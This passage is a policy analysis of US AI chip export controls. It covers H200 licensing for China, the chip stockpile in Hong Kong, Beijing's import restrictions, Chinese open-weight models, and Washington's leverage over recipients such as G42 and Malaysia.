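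Outside China, no recipient state is publicly known to have replaced Nvidia's chips with Huawei's because of American rules. Malaysia's announcement about Huawei's Ascend chips came closest, but nothing came of it. India built its own supercomputer when American conditions became too onerous, but it used processors it could still buy abroad. Southeast Asia is now a harder test. The Financial Times reported in late November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Buyers there now have a strong reason to consider Huawei, although the region has had spare computing capacity since Chinese tenants began to lose access.

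Models are easier to replace than chips. DW reports that the chip restrictions led Chinese companies to concentrate on open models built with "good enough" technology. If so, American policy helped create the rival that now supplies Singapore and Japan. But both countries could have used American models, so they probably chose Chinese ones more for price and control than because of restrictions. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

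### Nearly 900,000 approved chips

Washington has also tried allowing direct sales to China. BIS used to presume it would refuse export licences for chips like the H200. Since January 2026, under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), it has decided case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies with a TPP of 15,800, but the B200's TPP of 36,000 is too high. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists further conditions. A seller can't ship more than half as many chips to China as to American customers, an independent laboratory has to test the chips in the United States, and the US government collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the country for testing.

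Mast's committee published the licensing figures in November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers and BIS approved 879,868, mainly H200s and AMD's similar MI325X. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as slightly more, so the approvals come to at least 880,000 H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and more than Huawei's capacity for 2026, which is at most about 570,000 H100e if every chip is a 910C.

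Few of the approved chips have reached mainland China. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very small. By November several big internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which puts the total in the tens of thousands. Unnamed sources told Reuters that another 600,000 were still in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't let them in.

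The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending on 25 October, enough for about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. At that price, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion. Either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of the stockpile as sales, or the sources overstated its size. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia has since stopped these shipments without giving a reason.

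Beijing's refusal seriously weakens Trump's argument. Chinese companies wanted the H200s, but their government approves each purchase and has told them to prefer Chinese chips for running models. American sales can't displace many Huawei chips if officials ration the American ones. The companies still want Nvidia's chips, though. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, which don't need a licence, for more than $35 billion. On the grey market, the price of an eight-chip H200 server roughly tripled in the year to October. That suggests a shortage, to which both Beijing's import limits and Washington's controls contributed.

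### What should a transit state make of this?

A Malaysian customs officer may now have to stop the same model of chip that BIS has approved for Tencent. This can be consistent, because governments often ban unlicensed trade in goods that they allow under licence. The easier policy also covers only exports from the United States, so BIS would still presume refusal for an H200 going from Penang to Shanghai.

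The licences weaken Washington's argument to Malaysia. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military* quotes a letter from two members of Congress, noting that the Justice Department had recently called these chips "integral to modern military applications". It is hard to explain why companies on the Pentagon's list may have 272,000 chips that are so dangerous. If the chips are safe under the right conditions, Malaysia may ask why it should pay for inspections that protect an American licensing system and its 25 per cent tariff. BIS now decides case by case whether a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers can buy H200s, just as it does for Alibaba.

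### Has dependence given Washington influence?

Washington has gotten some recipients to loosen their ties with China or guard their chips more closely. The best example is G42, which cut its Chinese ties while seeking American chips and investment. Malaysia also introduced its permit rule for AI chips under American pressure.

There is no comparable public case in which the threat of losing chips changed how a recipient's army or police used AI. Washington has rarely tried to use the threat this way, and it upgraded the UAE's status partly as a reward for fighting alongside the United States. If Washington carried out the threat against a big customer, American companies would lose sales and the government might lose an ally.

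The United States had influence over G42 only because China couldn't supply chips as good. The case for selling and the case for restriction therefore both depend on Nvidia's chips being hard to replace. If Huawei could fill a large Gulf order, a threat to withhold American chips would be much less effective.

### What would count against each position?

The case for restriction would look much weaker if Chinese developers lost their overseas computing power and kept up anyway. If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 around January, about six months behind the best American models, that could be an early sign. A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be stronger evidence, because smuggling and rental couldn't explain it. The evidence already suggests that chip restrictions are not a complete answer to military use, because guiding drones and analysing intelligence take so little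 computing power.

China's limits on chip imports already count against the argument that selling it chips will make it dependent. Elsewhere, the argument would fail if a country that relied on American chips broke the conditions of supply and kept receiving them, or if it was cut off and replaced them within about a year. G42's special status expires in April 2027, so BIS will soon have to show whether it will withhold chips from a company that hasn't met its terms.

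The claim that denial is futile would be wrong if open-weight models fell more than a year behind and stayed there, or if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. The fairness argument is harder to test, but it would be weaker if poorer countries gained little from published models, or if someone used one to cause serious harm that a closed model's safeguards would have prevented.
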